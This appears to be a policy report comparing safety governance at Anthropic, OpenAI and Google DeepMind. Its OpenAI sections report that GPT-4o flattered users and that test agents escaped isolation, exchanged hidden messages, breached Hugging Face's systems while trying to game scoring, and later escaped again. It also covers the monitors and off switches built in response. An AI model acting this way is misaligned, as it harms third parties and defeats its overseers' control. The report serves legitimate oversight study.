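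The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee who oversees how the policy is carried out. The officer proposes updates, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of breaches and interprets unclear wording. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took on the role in October 2024. Because the officer gives final approval, the role belongs to the first line under Schuett's test, and somebody else has to provide an independent check.

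The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023: Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, who ran global health charities; Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano; and Zach Robinson, who ran a charity in the effective altruism movement. Matheny and Christiano have since left, and Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, joined in 2025.

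The board must consult the trustees about a change to the policy but can go ahead even if they object. The trustees could later elect different directors, though that takes time. They have more power over some individual decisions. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But because this veto comes only from the policy, the board could remove it after consulting the Trust.

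### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic doesn't label its revisions as tighter or looser, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the changelog.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Set out safeguards for each level of dangerous ability | Starting point |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Added a threshold for automated AI research; replaced fixed tests with a general case for safety; gave the officer more duties | Looser on testing, tighter on oversight |
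| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause; introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
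| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave the Trust powers over outside reviews of risk reports | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; changed the rules for reports on single models | Unclear from the changelog |
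| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; let fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; required Anthropic to disclose where it redacts | Mostly looser |

Anthropic first revised its Responsible Scaling Policy after 392 days. After version 3.0, it made four more revisions in 134 days. As of November 12, 2026, the policy page had no entry later than August's risk report, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

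A company can revise its policy often without abandoning its promises. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave outsiders more power, and several other changes fixed wording that people had misread. The threshold for automated AI research was especially hard to define. In version 3.0 Anthropic described a model that could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI as a whole improved twice as fast or that each researcher became twice as productive. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning. That threshold is much harder to reach, because doubling what researchers put in doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two such gains, or a factor of 81.

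In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that AI tools don't meet the threshold if they only keep progress steady, even if it would have slowed sharply without them. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of AI dramatically speeding up its own improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. The reasoning is sound, but the change also means that Anthropic can rely much more heavily on AI in its research before it has to do anything more under the policy.

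Anthropic records these changes well, but the small ones are easiest to follow. In May 2026, its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the policy far more. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement.

### The shortfalls of the first year

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it also published a review of how well it had kept to version 1.0. Anthropic had found four shortfalls:

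- Staff completed the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced some of the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's ability to act autonomously, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
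- In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The policy called for a sixfold margin to allow for further scaling.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk. This is easy to believe about a three-day delay, but the incomplete tests matter more, because a model that doesn't do its best in a test may appear safer than it is. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought they were unlikely to have hidden much ability. Nobody outside the company checked this judgement as part of the review.

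Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls partly by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the wording about autonomy tests and replaced the sixfold margin with rougher estimates. It responded to the fourth, incomplete tests, mainly by having staff keep track of such gaps. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

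Anthropic had good reasons to change the rules. Nobody could reliably predict how a model six times larger would behave, so the old margin implied more precision than the tests had. But a company that writes its own rules and reviews its own compliance can always blame a missed commitment on how the rule was written. Readers can judge whether the rule was really at fault only if the company publishes what it missed, as Anthropic did here.

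### Leaving insiders out of the security standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, covers models that might help people with modest resources to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes filters that block dangerous answers, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

The ASL-3 security standard had never covered theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of the policy widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. Later that month, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, under an easier security standard than its policy had set a few weeks earlier.

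Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from many people using a model without its filters, and the company thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the filters, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, the company worried more about an AI system sabotaging work from inside than about a stolen copy.

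The argument about weapons is incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights could publish them and give large numbers of people the model without its filters. Anthropic can repair its filters after somebody finds a jailbreak, but it can't recall a published model. The small number of employees capable of stealing the weights makes a theft less likely, but not less harmful. Anthropic does take insiders seriously in other settings. It currently recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access.

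The amendment's timing is harder to defend than its reasoning. Anthropic may have looked closely at insider threats only because the standard was about to apply, and concluded that the old wording was wrong. Or it may have found that it couldn't meet the old wording in time. It isn't clear from the changelog which happened. Because the amendment came in the same month as the safeguards, outsiders had little chance to ask before the decision mattered.

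### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would presumably have to stop. Anthropic removed this language in Version 3.0 in February 2026.

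*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the old promise had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people understood the promise to be binding.

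Under version 3.0 and its successors, Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It now recommends stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop theft by hostile states, to the whole industry without committing to adopt them alone. It also promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that meet the threshold for automated AI research:

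- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Whether it must wait therefore depends on its own judgement of its rivals.

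#### Why Anthropic dropped it

The main reason Anthropic gives for changing the policy is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but wanted to change the policy before it did.

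Its announcement of version 3.0 adds that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue confidently that the models pose little risk. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the models are dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the trials finish.

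The ambiguity of the thresholds was especially troublesome because, under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one could force Anthropic to build very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk. Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company considered defining the later levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

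The collective action problem is real, but every leading developer can tell itself that the world is safer if it stays at the front, and each has a commercial reason to believe this. If each continues for as long as the others do, none will stop. Anthropic answers that only regulation or agreement among companies can solve this problem. The disagreement is partly about whether a pause by one company would make regulation more likely.

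#### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset people. He argued that Anthropic had never really bound itself, since it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily get a different impression.

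The official announcement explains the new structure without mentioning a pause. Karnofsky was more direct, and Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". They also report his account of how much effort ASL-3 had taken.

His defence fits the wording of the old policy, but it doesn't fully answer those who felt misled. The impression that the promise was firm made Anthropic look more trustworthy than its rivals. Williams and Freund point out that the company failed to correct that impression.

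#### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, at first disliked the update but came to see it more favourably. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. Pausing as promised would have been a credible warning that could have moved others to act, and a report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would have much less effect. They also worried that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy would now weaken their own without adding anything in return.

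They still preferred the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they had always thought unlikely. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have encouraged it to play down the risk that its own models added. Instead, it dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. They thought being honest about the constraints was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow.

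Their judgement depends on the new disclosures being useful. One of these is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as firm commitments. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as the combined efforts of bug bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on October 6. Anyone can see the target and the deadline, which is an improvement on vague promises about future safety levels. But Anthropic chose the goal and assessed its own success. Williams and Freund wanted firmer commitments alongside such goals, such as a minimum number of staff for the work or board approval before releasing very capable models.

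They also noted a less prominent change in version 3.0, which removed a threshold and left only a higher one. Under the old policy, a model would have crossed the removed threshold if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but said that it was getting harder to be confident.

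As in May 2025, Anthropic loosened a commitment just as it was about to apply. This time it had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, without waiting for the threshold, and the new risk reports continue that work. The public may therefore get much of the same analysis, but the analysis is no longer required to reach a particular conclusion.

### Reaching a threshold without the old promise

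The argument about incentives was soon tested. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner, the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in its current models. A week earlier, it had told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold.

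This is what one would expect from Anthropic's argument. Once crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause, the company declared it crossed, based on a forecast rather than waiting for firmer evidence. Other possible explanations are that its models had improved a great deal since February and that a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose known risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

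The declaration commits Anthropic to several projects, including keeping central records of all its critical AI development and having AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It doesn't by itself require the company to slow down, but Anthropic did. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

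In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these steps as voluntary and said the company hoped to formalise them over time. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The delay shows that a company can hold back without having promised to, but also how much the decision then depends on the people in charge. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, while Anthropic adopted a much shorter one.

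Anthropic may still update the policy to reflect what it is doing. It told investors that it was considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### New powers for the Trust and a channel for staff

Version 3.2 allowed the trustees to check what executives tell them by asking for an outside review of all or part of a risk report, even when the policy doesn't otherwise require one. Anthropic must now also get the trustees' approval for its choice of outside reviewers and brief the trustees regularly on its models, tests and safeguards.

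These powers address the most likely weakness of ethics boards, which is a lack of information and expert help. But unlike DeepMind Health's panel, the trustees can't choose their own experts. They can only accept or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report a possible breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to other recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command. If the report is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. It updates the board on all reports every quarter, and promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

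In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channel so that staff could also ask informally whether something might be a breach, and it published the change in March. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This gives staff another option if they think the internal process has failed.

The reporting rules let Anthropic tell the public about a serious breach but don't require it to, and they don't mention the Trust. A more basic limit is that employees can report only breaches of the policy as it stands, so they have less to report each time Anthropic turns a firm commitment into a goal or a recommendation. The engineers at Larkfield who skipped the biology test hadn't broken their company's rule, so a reporting channel like this wouldn't have caught the problem.

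### Can the board bind itself?

The policy clearly binds people below the board. A research lead, for example, can't waive a safeguard because a launch is close. Anthropic says it developed better filters against weapons requests because it needed them to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard. The company's account of its own success deserves some caution, but it did put the safeguards into use.

Anthropic's board can't ignore the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking its word, but it can change the policy and then comply with the new version. California's Senate Bill 53 does little to prevent this, because Anthropic deals with its duties under such laws in separate documents and describes the policy as voluntary. The main restraint on the board is the reaction of employees, customers, investors and the trustees, who can all read the changelog.

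That restraint works best when people have time to react. Anthropic could give them time by publishing any loosened commitment three months before it takes effect, while letting stricter ones apply at once. The company would sometimes have to keep a bad rule for a few months, as it did with the rushed three-month tests. But it could no longer relax a security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard. The board could still vote to abolish the waiting period, but that change would also take three months to take effect.

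## OpenAI: internal safety review before and after the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's chief executive decides on changes to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, whereas Anthropic's board of directors must approve any change to that company's policy. OpenAI's chief executive also has the final say on releasing a model unless the board intervenes. OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company, in the first version of the framework, from December 2023. OpenAI adopted the second version on April 15, 2025, and was still using it in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into another company's systems.

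### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development too.

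Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a closer look, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

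The recommendations go to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who can reject them and accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, so it can't block a release by delaying its advice. The group only advises, so it belongs to the second line, unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

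The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Executives brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it can review their decisions and demand reports. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Under the 2025 framework, the board can also reverse a decision or order a different course. But releases don't need the board's approval, so it will stop one only if it learns of a problem in time and chooses to step in.

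OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't define "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch called the second version clearly better than the first, but complained that it was too vague about how sure OpenAI had to be of its safeguards to be much of a commitment. The chief executive decides in each case whether the standard has been met, so the vagueness gives him a lot of freedom.

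### Changing the framework

The Safety Advisory Group also reviews proposed changes to the framework. As with releases, the group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board may reverse his decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it, a promise it could keep without changing or publishing anything.

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion risks because they didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It also gave safety drills less priority, but added more detail on safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes, including models that only staff use. Like several of Anthropic's revisions, this one loosened some requirements and tightened others.

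OpenAI has stricter rules for amending a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The advisory group and several senior managers, including the general counsel and the head of information security, can propose changes. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. These rules don't apply to the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI puts the commitments that go beyond the law.

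### The competitor clause

The second version of the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

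The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one company's model do less good when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The public acknowledgement offers protection because outsiders could challenge OpenAI's reasoning. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of its least careful competitor. If that company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective. Several companies with similar clauses could also weaken their safeguards in turn, each staying slightly more protective than the last.

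Even in ordinary reviews, the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this as an adjustment, so a competitor's carelessness could make a release easier to approve without anyone invoking the clause.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, ten days after adopting the second version, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and could feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

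In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it before release had liked it. Some expert testers, however, had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so these testers had no score to set against the favourable results. The company went with the users' reactions and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

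OpenAI then changed its launch review. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block the launch, even if staff couldn't measure them precisely and user tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to add tests for flattery and to let volunteers try some models before release.

The GPT-4o case was a failure of ordinary launch review rather than of the Safety Advisory Group. Flattery falls well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the framework covers a small update only if the model's abilities increase unexpectedly. The case still shows how internal review can fail. The reviewers had noticed something wrong, but OpenAI gave their warning less weight than numbers that didn't measure the problem.

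### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a difficult test of several models' hacking abilities. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The test was supposed to keep the agents, copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, away from the internet and from one another.

The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the date when Hugging Face cut off the agents. That date comes from the blogger Dubach, who took it from Hugging Face's own report.

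| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has repaired the affected service, but agents are communicating and reaching the internet again |
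| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's alert. When it disclosed the attack, it knew an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the meantime, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's research systems and gained control of a group of computers there.

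Accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI says its monitoring raised the alert and it then notified Hugging Face. California has since sued the company, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has tested the state's allegations. In both accounts, Hugging Face discovered the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

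### What the investigations found

OpenAI published its findings on August 26, after outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check its understanding of events. The most important finding for internal review is that some staff had seen the warning signs weeks earlier. The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, fixed it and let the tests resume. OpenAI conceded that some early signs should have led to a faster response, and that it had passed warnings on poorly.

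OpenAI also had monitors that could have caught the agents by reading their written reasoning and flagging signs of misbehaviour. The company was already using these monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

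On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

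OpenAI put more emphasis on cheating, but its evidence largely fits that conclusion. Most of the agents already had an answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. A reviewer might have reduced the danger before the test began by checking whether the tasks were solvable and whether an agent could safely give up.

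OpenAI wasn't planning to release the main model, so neither investigation dealt mainly with a bad release decision. The framework allows reviews during development and covers some agents that only staff use, but its normal sequence starts with test results, and here the test itself was dangerous. OpenAI also had a reason to run the test with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack appears less capable than it is. The framework therefore calls for testing versions that almost never refuse. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make the same test more than a hundred times less likely to lead to an attack on infrastructure.

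The Safety Advisory Group could therefore have done its job perfectly and still missed the attack. To stop it, somebody had to watch the agents as they worked, and somebody else had to understand the warning and end the test. An internal auditor could have helped earlier by asking which tests the monitors covered.

### New rules for training and testing

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. For Astra, its next major model, the rule covers all work with tools, including everyday use by staff. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

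The company also revised its incident plan to clarify when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or let it restart. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a significant change from early July, when OpenAI resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

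Along with these rules, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by being rewarded for success at tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It hadn't written that standard, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

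On August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, it named Astra its first Critical model. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI may have had good safeguards by then, but no finished new framework seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can't compare the release with a standard that OpenAI had set in advance.

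### A second escape and a cancelled release

On September 20 a model in training reached the live internet despite the new barriers. The new monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

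The September detection is better evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works than the company's reconstruction of the July attack. When OpenAI replayed the records of that attack through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the investigators had already used what they learned from the attack to improve the monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour, so a good result was likely. In September, the monitors caught a new escape as it happened. The barriers still failed, however, and one quick detection can't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

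Other evidence suggests the number isn't zero across the industry. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers found them. California counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Anthropic has also had incidents.

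A week after the September escape, OpenAI's launch review stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o even though staff had found a fault in how it behaved. When staff again found a fault before a public release in 2026, OpenAI held the model back. The launch rules it wrote after GPT-4o may have helped, since they make bad behaviour a reason to block a release. But circumstances had also changed. The Hugging Face attack had shown what an agent that exceeded its limits could do, regulators were watching, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Holding back a model that OpenAI badly needed while a competitor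 was pulling ahead would be stronger evidence that its safety review is an effective check on releases.

Internal review can therefore stop a release at OpenAI when its leaders take the reviewers' evidence seriously, but there is much less evidence that it can when they don't. As far as is publicly known, the board did not overrule the chief executive in either case, and overruling him is the only formal way to block a release he wants.

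### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every frontier reinforcement learning run and test, and to its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

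The larger change is in when reviews happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to public release. The model behind the July attack would have faced checks under this system even though OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI now also trains its frontier models without live internet access. The role of the older bodies is less certain, because OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

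OpenAI also wants staff to justify training before it continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it proposed that developers write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, about the risks of each frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework at the time and regarded the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal, but by November it had begun using safety cases. A safety case would give the advisory group something to review before a dangerous test, but it could still omit a warning that never reached the people writing it.

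On September 16 OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it is unsure of their significance, and in November it agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from within. It also revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to put faithfulness to human intent first. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet the spec.

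At the end of November, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its recent pause as costly and complained that it couldn't tell whether other developers had comparable standards. Common limits would weaken the case for the 2025 competitor clause, because a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage. But OpenAI left open who would enforce them, and the scores it published to help measure progress come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

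## Google DeepMind: safety councils and the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops the Gemini models, leaves the decision on a release to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", whereas OpenAI's safety policy names the person who decides. Google DeepMind has two internal councils that might fill this role, but it publicly describes both mainly as advisers.

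### The two councils

Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, "advising and partnering with" the teams that do the most important work. The council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its remit therefore includes research proposals like those Stanford's panel reads, as well as finished models.

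The AGI Safety Council focuses more narrowly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. The council analyses the risks of AGI, makes "recommendations on safety measures" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and works closely with the other council. In 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for a manager to run the council's operations.

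Google DeepMind doesn't appear to publish a full list of either council's members. The three known leaders are all senior employees, so they can learn of problems early, but they also share responsibility for the company's success. Outsiders don't know whether either council gives final approval for a release, so they can't place the councils in Schuett's three lines of defence.

### From a test result to a release

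Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. A lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, covers harm that would be "significant but not severe". One concerns weapons, and the other concerns models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their undermining human control.

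Staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, using early-warning evaluations based on specific ways the model could cause harm. They try to give the model suitable tools and computing power during these tests, since other people will build more capable systems around it.

Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so staff examine it more closely and write a response plan, which usually involves new safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, staff may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the first threshold was too cautious, but the framework doesn't specify who must agree to the change.

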